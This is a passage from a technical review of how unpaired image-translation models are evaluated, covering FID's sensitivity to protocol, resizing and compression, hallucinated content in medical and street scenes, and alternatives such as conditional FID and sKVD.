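A row for untranslated images can also reveal a translator that makes things worse. Yoshai and colleagues measured the texture inside kidney nuclei, using statistics such as contrast between nearby pixels, and calculated how far the distribution of each statistic was from that of permanent sections. The average divergence was 0.264 for untouched frozen sections, 0.193 for their own method and 0.347 for a modified CycleGAN. By this measure, the modified CycleGAN made the nuclei less like those in permanent sections. Their FID results have no row for untranslated images, and there the modified CycleGAN scored better than the standard one, at 63.85 against 79.32.

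Work on frozen sections often omits the FID of the untranslated images. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CREATE-FFPE*, compared five translators on thyroid tissue, with FIDs from 86.81 for their own method to 156.01 for AI-FFPE. They give no FID for the untranslated frozen images, so readers cannot tell whether AI-FFPE moved them towards the target or away from it. A baseline from another paper would not help. AI-FFPE's FID on lung tissue was 28.15 in the original study and 435.3 in *A Generative Foundation Model for Multimodal Histopathology* (2026), a difference that must come largely from the images and how each team processed and scored them.

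Diagnostic tests include untranslated images more often, because the obvious question is whether translation helps. Ozyoruk and colleagues took a classifier trained on permanent sections and tested it on images of frozen lung tissue before and after translation. Its AUC for distinguishing two cancers rose from 0.906 to 0.952. In kidney tests by Ho and colleagues, the same translator lowered the AUC by more than six points.

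A test of virtual staining can depend on the new stain itself. *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) treats FID as secondary because it can miss collagen structure. The paper ranks methods by the difference in collagen share between each virtual image and the matching real one. *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026) tests whether generated stains allow correct scoring of HER2, a protein used to guide breast cancer treatment. It uses untranslated images as the lower reference and real HER2 stains as the upper one.

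## Male-to-female faces: rankings that depend on the protocol and the second metric

In 2023, Torbunov and colleagues compared two models that turn photographs of men from CelebA-HQ into photographs of women. The models were UVCGAN, a modernised CycleGAN, and its successor UVCGANv2, which computes a target style for each input before generating the output. Under an earlier paper's protocol, their FIDs were almost identical, at 17.63 and 17.65. Under a more uniform protocol that Torbunov and colleagues devised, the FIDs were 30.0 and 24.2. Newer translators have appeared since, but the paper documents unusually well how an evaluation protocol can decide a ranking.

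### A setting that trades closeness for resemblance

UVCGANv2's main rivals were diffusion models. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced a simple way to translate with one. The developer trains the model on the target domain only, in this case women's faces. To translate a photograph x, the program adds noise,

x(t) = x + σ(t) z

where z is random Gaussian noise and its strength σ(t) grows with the start time t. The model then removes the noise. At t = 0 the output is the input itself, and at t = 1 it is a random sample from the model, unrelated to the input. Meng and colleagues used the method to turn coarse colour paintings into photographs. A later start lowered KID but moved the output further from the painting, and they recommend start times between 0.3 and 0.6. An unchanged painting looks nothing like a photograph, so KID and FID both expose it far more easily than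 an unchanged portrait.

Zhao, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *EGSDE*, added two terms that steer the denoising. One moves the image away from the input in the features of a classifier trained to tell the two domains apart. The other keeps a coarse, low-resolution version of the image close to that of the input. They also tried five start times on male-to-female translation:

| Start time | FID | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
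|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.66 | 22.71 | 0.639 |
| 0.4 | 47.13 | 21.48 | 0.605 |
| 0.5 | 42.09 | 20.35 | 0.574 |
| 0.6 | 36.07 | 19.09 | 0.534 |
| 0.7 | 30.59 | 17.48 | 0.472 |

FID improves at every step as the output moves away from the input. With StarGAN on CelebA, FID instead improved as the faces changed less. Here the reference set and the diffusion model's training set contain only women, so extra noise replaces more of the input with features typical of the target images. A start time of 0 would give the copy baseline, but the series begins at 0.3, and neither this paper nor the UVCGANv2 paper lists an FID for the untranslated images of men.

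Zhao and colleagues used two settings of EGSDE in their main comparison. The default had an FID of 41.93 and a PSNR of 20.35 decibels. The other started at 0.6 instead of 0.5 and gave more weight to leaving the source domain and less to staying near the input. Its FID was 30.61 and its PSNR 18.32. CUT scored 31.94 and 19.87, so the default setting was worse than CUT on FID but better on PSNR, and the other setting was the reverse. Paid participants, asked to consider both realism and faithfulness, preferred EGSDE to CUT in 58.6% of comparisons, even though the default version's FID was about ten points worse.

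Torbunov and colleagues reprinted these scores but gave CUT an FID of 46.61. That number is CUT's pixel distance in the original table, so they probably copied it from the wrong column. As a result, CUT appears to have a worse FID than the default EGSDE, when its FID was much better.

Later work still reports two settings. *Contrastive-SDE* (2025) uses the same face test images and lists a default setting and another "to improve FID", which also starts at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

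### The same models under two protocols

The table compares the FIDs under the protocol of Zhao and colleagues with the FIDs and KIDs under the uniform one.

| Model | FID, earlier protocol | FID, uniform protocol | KID × 100, uniform protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGSDE, default | 41.93 | 68.3 | 6.10 |
| EGSDE, second setting | 30.61 | 53.9 | 4.31 |
| UVCGAN | 17.63 | 30.0 | 0.74 |
| UVCGANv2 | 17.65 | 24.2 | 0.20 |

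The earlier protocol compares the translated test images with about 18,000 photographs of women from the training set, while the uniform one uses the 1,000 photographs of women in the test set. FID tends to rise when there are fewer images, which explains much of the general increase. The UVCGAN models had also trained on those 18,000 photographs, so the earlier protocol may reward close imitation of the training set.

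The earlier protocol also normalises each colour channel by subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. For red these are 0.485 and 0.229, so the range 0 to 1 becomes about −2.1 to 2.2. The uniform protocol skips this step. It shrinks the original photographs from 1,024 to 256 pixels with a filter that preserves detail well, and it calculates FID with a tested public library instead of custom code.

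The protocols differ in image size only in the animal tests. The earlier protocol compares 256-pixel translations with 512-pixel photographs, while the uniform one reduces all images to 256 pixels. This made little difference, as UVCGANv2 scored 44.76 and 44.2 on cat to dog under the two protocols.

Torbunov and colleagues did not change these steps one at a time, so the cause of the tie between UVCGAN and UVCGANv2 is unknown. Results on the original CelebA, which has about 16,000 men and 24,000 women in its test set, also suggest that UVCGANv2 is the better model by FID. It scored 4.7, and UVCGAN scored 9.6. But that test used the same software as the uniform protocol, so it does not rule out an effect of the software.

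Changing the protocol can also change every score without changing the ranking. On cat-to-dog translation, EGSDE's default setting scored 65.82, StarGAN v2 scored 54.88 and EGSDE's second setting scored 51.04. Under StarGAN v2's protocol, with ten outputs for each cat, the scores were 48.20, 36.37 and 31.14, respectively (the last from a slightly different version of the second setting).

### Resizing and compression

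Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so FID software has to resize almost every image. To shrink an image properly, a program must average over all the original pixels that fall within each new one. The more the image shrinks, the larger that area is. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2022) reports that the common TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of FID average over a small area of fixed size. When the original is large, these versions skip many of its pixels, and fine detail such as hair turns into jagged noise, called aliasing.

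They shrank the same 1,024-pixel photographs from FFHQ, a collection of faces, in different ways and computed the FID between the results, which would ideally be 0. It was 0.64 between two methods from Pillow, an image library that adjusts the area correctly. Compared with Pillow's bicubic method, PyTorch's method had an FID of 4.36 and TensorFlow's 4.34. By comparison, faces from StyleGAN2, a leading generator at the time, had an FID of only 2.98 when both the real and generated images were resized with Pillow's bicubic method. The FID rose to 7.45 when the generated faces were resized with PyTorch's method and the real photographs still with Pillow's.

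JPEG compression can matter even more. Real faces at 256 pixels, saved at a JPEG quality of 75, had an FID of 20.96 against the uncompressed versions, although the two look alike. Compression can also improve the score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on JPEG photographs of churches, and its FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48 when they compressed its outputs at a quality of 87, because the generator had not fully learned to reproduce the marks that compression leaves. This gives copying another advantage in image translation. If the source and target photographs went through the same compression, an unchanged input already has the marks that a translator would have to reproduce when it redraws a face.

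The resizing method can determine which version of a translator a developer keeps. When Parmar and colleagues scored saved versions of MUNIT, a translator they were training on horses and zebras, the top-ranked version depended on the resizing method. The scores were within about two points of one another.

The Clean-FID library makes scores from different papers easier to compare by resizing all images with Pillow's bicubic method and supplying ready-made statistics for common image collections. Its developers also advise storing images as lossless PNG files. Clean-FID scores can be higher than those from earlier methods. For example, a StyleGAN2 model of faces in artworks scored 65.32 with Pillow's bicubic resizing and 57.46 with PyTorch's resizing, presumably because better resizing preserves more of the detail in which real and generated images differ.

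### Pixel distance against CLIP and LPIPS

The ranking also depended on the faithfulness metric. In this table, pixel distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between input and output, and CLIP similarity compares the two images' CLIP features. Lower is better for pixel distance, LPIPS and landmark distance. UVCGANv2-C is the version trained with the penalty for departing from the colours of a shrunken copy of the input.

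| Model | Pixel distance | PSNR (dB) | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | Landmark distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGSDE, default | 43.41 | 20.35 | 0.637 | 0.116 | 0.0188 |
| EGSDE, second setting | 54.50 | 18.32 | 0.600 | 0.131 | 0.0227 |
| UVCGAN | 54.08 | 19.30 | 0.734 | 0.089 | 0.0129 |
| UVCGANv2 | 64.23 | 19.44 | 0.723 | 0.101 | 0.0152 |
| UVCGANv2-C | 47.94 | 21.18 | 0.720 | 0.093 | 0.0163 |

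The default EGSDE has the smallest pixel distance, but all three UVCGAN variants beat it on CLIP and LPIPS. UVCGANv2-C has the best PSNR, which is also a pixel measure. Pixel distance and PSNR always give the same order for a single pair of images, so the conflict must come from how the researchers averaged or calculated the scores.

EGSDE's lead in pixel distance also depends on the settings. When Torbunov and colleagues raised the weight of the colour penalty from 0 to 1, UVCGANv2's pixel distance fell from 62.6 to 37.7, but its FID under the uniform protocol rose from 24.2 to 33.1. At a weight of 0.4, its pixel distance was 43.3, practically equal to EGSDE's, and its FID was much lower (27.3 against 68.3), an advantage the table does not show. On cat to dog, the same increase in weight raised FID from 44.2 to 81.2, probably because turning a cat into a dog requires changing more of the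 image than turning a man into a woman.

Torbunov and colleagues argue that pixel distance often penalises harmless changes, such as a slightly warmer colour. Their examples show UVCGANv2 preserving expressions and bone structure that EGSDE loses. They selected some of these examples because UVCGANv2 scored much better on a distance measured between Inception features, so the pictures illustrate the argument but don't show how often it holds.

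The original UVCGAN scores best on CLIP, LPIPS and landmark distance. Torbunov and colleagues see this as UVCGANv2 trading some faithfulness for realism. But UVCGAN may also have left more of the masculine features in place, which would improve all three scores. The paper doesn't report target accuracy, which would help decide between these explanations.

### Features that should change and features that should stay

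Torbunov and colleagues distinguish domain-contrastive features, which translation should change, such as hair length, from domain-consistent features, which it should preserve, such as skin colour. Pixel distance counts changes to both. If a translator adds long dark hair in front of a pale wall, the distance rises sharply, even though the user asked for that change.

Their landmark distance leaves out the hair. A face-tracking program finds 468 points on the input face and the same points on the output, each with three coordinates. The distance is the average movement,

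(1/468) Σ ||aᵢ − bᵢ||

where aᵢ is the position of a point in the input and bᵢ its position in the output. The colour penalty reduced UVCGANv2's pixel distance from 64.23 to 47.94, yet the landmark distance rose slightly, from 0.0152 to 0.0163. The colours came closer to the input without the face keeping its shape any better.

A translator that copies its input gets a landmark distance of 0, the best possible score. The distance does not measure changes in skin colour or background, and it penalises movement that may be part of a good translation, for instance along the jaw.

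FID also gives facial features unequal weight. In *F?D* (2024), Kabra and Balakrishnan tested this with 1,427 synthetic faces and edited versions of each that differed, as far as possible, in only one attribute, such as a hat, a frown or wrinkles. They built pairs of image sets in which the share of faces with the attribute differed by 0 to 100 percentage points, and computed the Fréchet distance between the sets. With Inception features, hats had the largest effect on the distance, while frowning, wrinkles and fuller faces had very little. The same was true with features from SwAV, a network trained on ImageNet without class labels, so the labels alone cannot explain the unequal weighting.

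In a second test, Kabra and Balakrishnan blurred one region at a time in real photographs. Blurring the eyes had little effect on the distance in Inception or SwAV features, and blurring the nose or mouth also had little effect in SwAV features. Features from a face-recognition network responded to blurring in all three regions, while those from a network trained to classify sex, age and race responded strongly to hair length. Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend CLIP features, which responded to every attribute and region tested, over ImageNet features. The faces edited with a generator were not perfect pairs, because changing one attribute often changes others slightly.

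These results suggest that, for a translator that should make people frown, the source and target domains are close in Inception features. If so, leaving a face unchanged or blurring its eyes would raise the FID only a little, while accidentally adding hats to some outputs could raise it more than failing to add the frowns. This fits Kaneko and Harada's expression tests, in which a model that produced the requested expression only 0.7% of the time had one of the lowest FIDs.

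### Face evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*Source-Agnostic Image Translation Based on Latent Aware Adaptive Masking* (Dobrički and Hong, 2026) presents PM-Edit, which finds the parts of a man's photograph that don't fit a diffusion model trained on women and redraws only those parts. Dobrički and Hong also reran three older methods on CelebA-HQ, again comparing the outputs with women from the training set. One of them, ILVR, repeatedly restores the input's coarse content during denoising.

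| Method | FID, 2022 | FID, 2026 | SSIM, 2022 | SSIM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 46.12 | 60.17 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| SDEdit | 49.43 | 54.91 | 0.572 | 0.577 |
| EGSDE | 41.93 | 48.50 | 0.574 | 0.579 |

The SSIM scores hardly changed, so the new outputs were probably about as close to their inputs as the old ones. But the FIDs rose by about 5 to 14 points, and ILVR and SDEdit swapped places in the FID ranking. Differences in scoring are a likely cause, although SSIM alone cannot prove that the old and new images were alike.

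PM-Edit had the best KID, SSIM and LPIPS but ranked third on FID, with 50.99 against 45.04 for the leader, CycleDiffusion. Dobrički and Hong consider KID and LPIPS more reliable, partly because FID is inaccurate for small sets of images. Their argument is reasonable, but it favours their own method, and PM-Edit gets a better LPIPS score for every part of the photograph it leaves unchanged. Their comparison omits target accuracy, the untranslated photographs of men, and UVCGANv2, whose FID of 17.65 came from nominally the same type of reference set.

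Repeated training runs help readers judge small differences. *Friction-Augmented Drifting Models for Resource-Efficient Domain Translation* (2026) reports male-to-female FIDs of 6.94 and 6.98 for two methods, averaged over three runs, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.69). *UniCycleFlow* uses only one run per method, but it specifies the Inception weights, image format and resizing step. It also scores every method it reran with the same software.

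Even when two translators have a real tie on FID, they can differ in how well they preserve individual faces. *Tight Bounds for Schrödinger Potential Estimation in Unpaired Data Translation* (2025) compares two face translators with FIDs of 24.1 and 24.0. In its sample images, one preserves skin tone and face shape better than the other, although the paper says the examples were chosen to show the method's strengths.

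*Dynamic Neural Optimal Transport for Subset Alignment* (2026) comes closest to scoring the two kinds of feature separately. It divides FFHQ faces by sex and by age, and uses a classifier for each. For young-to-old translation, the age classifier checks whether the output face looks old, and the sex classifier checks whether apparent sex is unchanged. For male-to-female translation, the classifiers swap roles. A generator that copies its input would score almost perfectly on the attribute that should stay and very badly on the one that should change. However, the test covers only one feature that should stay, so a translator could replace a young man with an unrelated young woman and pass both checks.

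## Realistic pictures with the wrong content

A translator changes too much if it turns a photograph of a young man into a portrait of an unrelated young woman. FID does not detect this error because shuffling the outputs among the inputs leaves it unchanged. Suppose a program converts handwritten digits into printed ones, and every digit is equally common in both sets. It turns each 3 into a convincing printed 7 and each 7 into a convincing printed 3, but converts the other digits correctly. Its outputs contain the same mixture of printed digits as a correct translator's, so its FID is the same and can be zero.

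### Why a perfect match leaves the translation open

Training on unpaired images does not prevent a translator from changing an image's content. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, give the example of a handwritten 7 that becomes a printed 3 even though the outputs match the target distribution perfectly. They assume that one intended function changes the style of each image and keeps its content. A developer with unpaired images can only search for an invertible function whose outputs follow the target distribution, and many functions besides the intended one meet that condition.

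Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, explain this with measure-preserving automorphisms. These are functions that rearrange the members of a distribution but leave the distribution as a whole unchanged. For a normal distribution with mean μ, one example is the reflection

m(x) = 2μ − x

Suppose one feature of the handwritten digits follows N(0,1), and the correct translation adds 5 to it. An input of 1.5 should become 6.5, but a generator that flips the input's sign before adding 5 produces 3.5. Both translations produce outputs that follow N(5,1), so both have an FID of 0. Under mild conditions, all continuous distributions allow such rearrangements, which change individual outputs but leave their overall distribution the same.

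CycleGAN's cycle loss does not prevent this error. A second generator can undo the reflection and recover 1.5 from 3.5, which makes the loss zero.

Unpaired translation nevertheless often works. *Integrating Categorical Semantics into Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Lavoie, Ahmed and Courville, 2020) cites earlier work that attributes CycleGAN's success mainly to network designs that favour simple mappings. A simple mapping tends to leave shapes and positions unchanged, which may protect the content but can also cause under-translation.

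Extra information can identify the intended translation. Shrestha and Fu require one function to match several pairs of subsets at once, such as photographs of men with male cartoons and photographs of women with female ones. For digits, matching 3s with 3s and 7s with 7s rules out the swap. They had earlier proved that the solution is unique if the subsets are varied enough, meaning that for any two separate regions of the source domain, at least one subset has a larger share of its images in one region than in the other.

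They tested the idea on 5,000 CelebA-HQ photographs and 4,084 Bitmoji cartoon faces, with sex as the extra label. Ordinary flow matching, which learns to move images gradually from one distribution to the other, had an FID of 43.23, while their version had 22.20. DreamSim, a distance between each input and its output, fell from 0.66 to 0.59. EGSDE had the lowest DreamSim, 0.56, but also the worst FID, 69.93, which suggests that it changed its inputs too little.

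The method in the 2026 paper needs much less information. In theory, a single matched pair is enough if each input feature affects only a few output features. In the one-feature example, the only continuous, invertible functions that turn N(0,1) into N(5,1) are x + 5 and 5 − x. They agree only at x = 0, so almost any matched pair shows which one is right.

To test this, Shrestha and colleagues trained translators to rotate handwritten digits by 90 degrees, a task with a known correct output. Their method, given one matched pair, had an average pixel error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for a method that used the label of every digit, 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.81 for CUT. Translating outlines of shoes into rotated photographs was harder and took ten matched pairs. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training and to images that only roughly meet the theorem's conditions.

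### FID and accuracy on the same digits

In *GMapLatent*, Zeng, Chang and colleagues (2025) translated handwritten Chinese numerals into Arabic ones. They used a classifier trained on real Arabic digits to count how often the output showed the right number. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Method | FID | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| KPG-RL-MBP | 6.54 | 76.14% |
| TCR | 6.90 | 36.21% |
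| CycleGAN | 6.99 | 22.72% |
| W2GAN | 12.04 | 34.21% |
| GMapLatent, all images | 13.75 | 94.50% |
| OT-ICNN | 14.37 | 29.12% |
| GMapLatent, outliers removed | 83.73 | 94.20% |
| KPG-RL-BP | 157.38 | 74.51% |

The three lowest FIDs are within half a point of one another, but the corresponding accuracies range from 23% to 76%. CycleGAN produced the wrong digit more than three-quarters of the time, yet its FID was about half that of the most accurate method. Across all eight rows, the rank correlation between FID and accuracy, with both ranked from best to worst, is −0.19.

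The table does not compare the methods fairly, because GMapLatent uses the classes to line up the two domains and the KPG-RL methods use selected key points, while CycleGAN is given no information about which numerals correspond. The table does still show how little FID reflects content.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with photographs of lions, tigers and wolves, each with a designated partner among cats, foxes and leopards. CycleGAN produced the right partner in 30.27% of cases, slightly below the one third expected by chance, and had an FID of 78.56. KPG-RL-MBP produced the right partner in 77.27%, but its FID was slightly worse, at 81.02.

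Lavoie and colleagues ran a similar experiment with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of house numbers cut from street photographs. Translating from MNIST to SVHN, CycleGAN kept the digit in 10.89% of cases, with an FID of 46.3. EGSC-IT, which had some help from labels, kept it in 47.72% of cases, but its FID was worse, at 72.43. Their own method, CatS-UDT, groups the digits without labels and penalises any output that falls into a different group from its input. It did best on both measures, keeping the digit in 95.63% of cases with an FID of 39.72. A method can therefore preserve content and match the target set, but the results for CycleGAN and EGSC-IT show that doing better on one does not guarantee doing better on the other.

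Their second task was turning sketches of five kinds of object into photographs. They computed FID separately for each kind because a translator may produce realistic images "that are semantically unrelated to the sketch translated". Over all images, CatS-UDT scored 58.69 and StarGAN v2 scored 65.00, a gap of about 6 points. For flowers alone, they scored 137.01 and 209.91, a gap of about 73. Smaller image sets raise FID, but they do so for both methods, so set size probably does not explain the larger gap.

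Digit accuracy can also mislead. A house-number classifier might well classify a handwritten 3 correctly, in which case an unchanged image would count as a success. When Lavoie and colleagues set the penalty for changing groups too high, the outputs looked like a mixture of the two domains.

### When tumours are more common in the target set

In the digit swap, both sets had the same content in the same proportions. When the proportions differ, a faithful translator cannot reach the lowest possible FID. Suppose a feature equals 1 in brain scans that show a tumour and 0 in all others. The share of scans with tumours is q in the source set and p in the target set. A translator that keeps every tumour and adds none has

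FID = (q − p)² + (√(q(1 − q)) − √(p(1 − p)))²

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. To bring it down to 0, the translator must show tumours in half of its outputs, so it has to add them to at least 30 of every 100 scans, or more than a third of the healthy ones. If tumours are rarer in the target set than in the source set, it has to erase them.

A discriminator creates the same pressure during training. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) measured the effect on brain scans by converting FLAIR images into T1 images, two kinds of MR scan that show the same tissue with different contrast. Their 1,700 slices came from BRATS2013, a collection of synthetic scans, and half contained tumours. They trained on 1,400 slices and tested on 300, 53% of which showed tumours.

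They trained three kinds of model:

- CycleGAN learned from unpaired slices. Half of the source slices always had tumours, but the share in the target set ranged from 0% to 100%.
- A conditional GAN learned from matched pairs, and its discriminator saw each input together with its output. The share of tumours varied in both domains at once.
- A third network also learned from matched pairs but had no discriminator. It only minimised the difference between its output and the correct image, pixel by pixel.

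With 11 tumour shares, this made 33 models. A separate classifier, which was right on 80% of test images, then labelled each translated slice as showing a tumour or not.

With CycleGAN, the share of outputs classified as having tumours rose with the share of tumours in the target training set. It removed tumours from scans of sick patients when the target set had none, and added them to healthy brains when every target image had one. Classifications of the conditional GAN's outputs varied less, though its pixel error still changed with the tumour share. The network without a discriminator changed least, and failed mainly when it had to translate tumours after training without any. After training only on slices with tumours, it could still translate healthy ones, probably because slices with tumours also contain healthy tissue.

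The classifier misclassified one image in five, so its label for a single slice is weak evidence. But a fixed error rate would not produce a trend that follows the make-up of the training set. Cohen and colleagues also show slices that the classifier labelled correctly for all 33 models. Even in these slices, the tumours faded in the output of models trained on few tumours and grew in the output of models trained on many.

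The two extremes are much more lopsided than most hospital collections, and Cohen and colleagues call their opening example a caricature. They did not report FID, but CycleGAN learned to match the same distribution that an evaluator would use as the reference set, so inventing tumours brought the images closer to that reference, which would lower FID. They advise doctors not to interpret such images without tools that verify the translation. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, repeats the warning and suggests adding a penalty for errors inside tumour outlines where experts have drawn them.

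### Trees in the sky

Unequal content is common outside medicine too. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) argues that most available collections have this problem, except for a few originally built as matched pairs, such as maps and aerial photographs. One of its examples is translating Grand Theft Auto V frames into Cityscapes photographs.

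*Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* shows that game frames are more likely to have sky at the top, while Cityscapes photographs are more likely to have trees there. The photographs also tend to show a star logo at the bottom, on the bonnet of the car carrying the camera. A discriminator can use these differences to recognise game frames, so the generator learns to remove them. MUNIT painted trees into the sky, while CUT and CyCADA added star logos. These three translators ranked second to fourth out of ten on KID.

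Richter and colleagues conclude that KID does not fit the task because it compares high-level content, which the translator is supposed to preserve. A faithful translator keeps the layout of the game's streets, so its KID cannot fall below a certain level. A program could reach the lowest KID by ignoring the game and returning real street photographs.

Their alternative is the semantically aligned Kernel VGG Distance (sKVD), which compares only patches with similar content:

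1. Cut square patches, one eighth of the image size, from maps that label every pixel as road, car, sky and so on.
2. Shrink each patch of labels to 16 by 16, which gives a list of 256 labels.
3. For each game patch, find the street patch with the most matching labels, and keep the pair if more than half of them match.
4. Compute the squared distance between the two sets of image patches with the same kernel as KID, but on features from one of five depths of the VGG network.

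If a translator paints a tree into the sky, the patch is still labeled "sky", so the calculation compares the tree with real sky. The table gives the results for the fourth depth, with both distances multiplied by 1,000.

| Images | KID | sKVD |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified game frames | 41.44 | 56.89 |
| PhotoWCT | 56.67 | 13.83 |
| CUT | 21.18 | 21.31 |
| MUNIT | 15.72 | 18.40 |
| CyCADA | 12.30 | 6.38 |
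| Richter and colleagues | 10.95 | 3.61 |

PhotoWCT has the worst KID in the table, but its sKVD is better than CUT's and MUNIT's. The unmodified frames have the worst sKVD at this depth, so here the metric detects copying as well as hallucination. CyCADA remains second despite its star logos, perhaps because they cover only a small part of each image.

The winner's margin may be inflated, because the method of Richter and colleagues uses VGG features in its own discriminator. Paid workers also found its images more realistic than those of every alternative in a survey of 50,000 comparisons, but they did not judge whether the content had survived. sKVD does not fully check that either. It treats any two cars as equivalent, so a translator could replace one car with another and keep its score.

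### Changing what the discriminator compares

Developers can also make a translator less likely to invent content. Richter and colleagues showed their discriminator patches that covered about 7% of the image, where earlier methods had used 30% to 50%. They also paired game patches with street patches that had similar VGG features. In a shorter training run, randomly chosen patches 400 pixels wide gave an sKVD of 9.50 at the fourth depth. Reducing the width to 196 pixels lowered it to 4.30, and matching the patches by content lowered it further to 3.61.

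Another remedy is to give some images more weight than others. In the tumour example, 20% of the source scans and 50% of the target scans show tumours. If each target scan with a tumour has a weight of 0.4 and each healthy one a weight of 1.6, the weighted share of tumours in the target set is also 20%. The translator then doesn't need to add tumours to match the weighted target set. An evaluator could use the same weights to compute the mean and covariance of the reference set for FID. Both uses require knowing which target scans show tumours and what share of the source scans do.

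In *Unaligned Image-to-Image Translation by Learning to Reweight*, Xie, Gong and colleagues (2021) learn the weights without labels. Their example is a translator from selfies to cartoon faces, trained on a cartoon collection that also contains bodies and book pages. They assume that images with a counterpart in the other domain are quicker to translate. The discriminator therefore soon accepts translations of faces, while translations of book pages keep a high loss. Two additional networks set the weights and can reduce the total loss by giving the difficult images less weight.

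Without a constraint, these networks could put all the weight on a few easy images. Xie and colleagues prevent this by penalising the Euclidean norm of the weights. For n images, the weights must add up to n. The norm is √n if every image has a weight of 1, and n if a single image has all the weight, so the penalty favours using more images. In their experiments, the unwanted images received weights close to 0.

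This approach suits collections that contain irrelevant material, but it could be harmful in medicine. If the target set has no tumours, scans with tumours have no counterpart there. The method would tend to give them low weights, so the translator would learn little about images it will have to handle in a hospital.

### Conditional FID

Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance*, add the input to the calculation. Their measure, CFID, requires three images for each test case: the input x, the correct output y and the generated output g. It asks how far the distribution of generated outputs for a given input is from the distribution of correct ones, and averages the answer over all inputs. For Gaussian features, the formula is

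CFID = ||m(y) − m(g)||² + Tr(D C(x,x)⁻¹ Dᵀ) + Tr(C(y|x) + C(g|x) − 2(C(y|x)^(1/2) C(g|x) C(y|x)^(1/2))^(1/2))

where m is a mean and D = C(y,x) − C(g,x). The matrix C(y,x) records how the features of the correct output vary with those of the input, and C(g,x) does the same for the generated output. C(y|x) is the covariance that remains in y after a linear prediction from x:

C(y|x) = C(y,x)-free part of C(y,y) = C(y,y) − C(y,x) C(x,x)⁻¹ C(x,y)

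The term with the means is the same as in FID. The term with D is new, and it grows when the outputs depend on the inputs in the wrong way. The last term compares how much the outputs can vary for each input.

Suppose the swapped-digit example has equal numbers of 3s and 7s, and a single feature that is −1 for a 3 and +1 for a 7. A correct translator keeps the value, so y = x, while the swap gives g = −x. All means are 0 and all variances are 1, so FID is 0. But C(y,x) is 1 and C(g,x) is −1, so D is 2 and the new part of the formula equals 4. The input fully determines both y and g, so the last part is 0 and CFID is 4. If the translator ignored the input and produced a 3 or a 7 at random, C(g,x) would be 0 and the last two parts would contribute 1 each. CFID would then be 2, and FID would still be 0.

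A copying generator needs a separate check, because it keeps every digit and would score 0 on that feature. Setting g = x in the formula and cancelling terms leaves

CFID(copies) = average of ||y − x||²

which is the mean squared distance between each input and its own correct translation. This is 0 only if the images needed no change in the first place, and it is never smaller than the copies' FID. The difference matters most when the reference set mixes both domains. In the earlier swap of cats and dogs, copying had an FID of 0. If the correct change moves the snout feature by 1 in either direction, the CFID of copying is 1.

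A translator can still get a better CFID by changing too little. In the earlier example with strong artefacts, full translation had an FID of 4 and copying had an FID of 1. If the correct output keeps each input's texture, the CFIDs are also 4 and 1. Copying would also score well on edits that barely change the Inception features, such as adding a frown.

Soloveitchik and colleagues tested CFID on translators that rotate CelebA faces. They compared pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs, with MUNIT, which does not.

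| Model | FID | CFID | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix | 41.23 | 62.39 | 17.78 |
| MUNIT | 37.02 | 91.82 | 8.54 |

MUNIT's faces looked slightly better but had nothing to do with the inputs. FID ranked MUNIT first, while CFID and PSNR ranked it last.

PSNR would have been enough to find that error. CFID is more useful when several outputs are correct, as in colouring an outline of a shoe. A version of Augmented CycleGAN that drew only black and red shoes had a better PSNR than one that varied its colours (17.78 against 15.74 decibels) but a much worse CFID (45.81 against 26.57). The varied version also had a better FID, so only CFID was better for the better model in both experiments. When Soloveitchik and colleagues compared models that had all learned from matched pairs, FID and CFID usually agreed.

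A related approach joins the input and output features into one list and computes an ordinary Fréchet distance between the real and generated pairs. The result depends on the weight given to the input. If the input features are multiplied by w, the swapped digits score 4w² for w below 1 and 4 for larger values. At w = 0 the input has no influence and the score is the ordinary FID. Soloveitchik and colleagues prove for the general case that the joint distance approaches CFID as w grows.

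CFID requires a correct output for every test image, so it can't be used for cat-to-dog translation or frozen tissue sections. It also needs more images than FID for a stable estimate. Soloveitchik and colleagues used 50,000 test faces, and enlarged the shoe test set to 10,000 images because the original few hundred were not enough. With fewer images than features, C(x,x) has no inverse, and the calculation needs an artificial correction.

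### Checking attributes one at a time

*Evaluation of Correctness in Unsupervised Many-to-Many Image Translation* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2022) evaluates translators using labelled attributes instead of matched pairs. These translators receive a second image, the guide, which shows the features that the target domain adds. To turn a woman into a man, for instance, the translator should take the beard from the guide and the head position from the input.

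In ordinary collections, it is often unclear which features should change and which should stay. Bashkirova and colleagues therefore build domains in which the answer is known. From CelebA they selected black-haired men with varied facial hair, and smiling young women with varied hair colour. When a woman becomes a man, the hair should turn black, the facial hair should match the guide's, and features that vary in both groups, such as glasses, should match the input's. A classifier reads the attributes of the output, and four scores summarise the result:

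- Translation quality is how often the output has the attributes that every member of the target domain shares, when the input did not have them.
- Transfer is how often the output takes a domain-specific attribute from the guide, when the input and guide differ.
- Preservation is how often the output keeps a shared attribute of the input, when the input and guide differ.
- Bias is how often an attribute changes although the input and guide agree on it.

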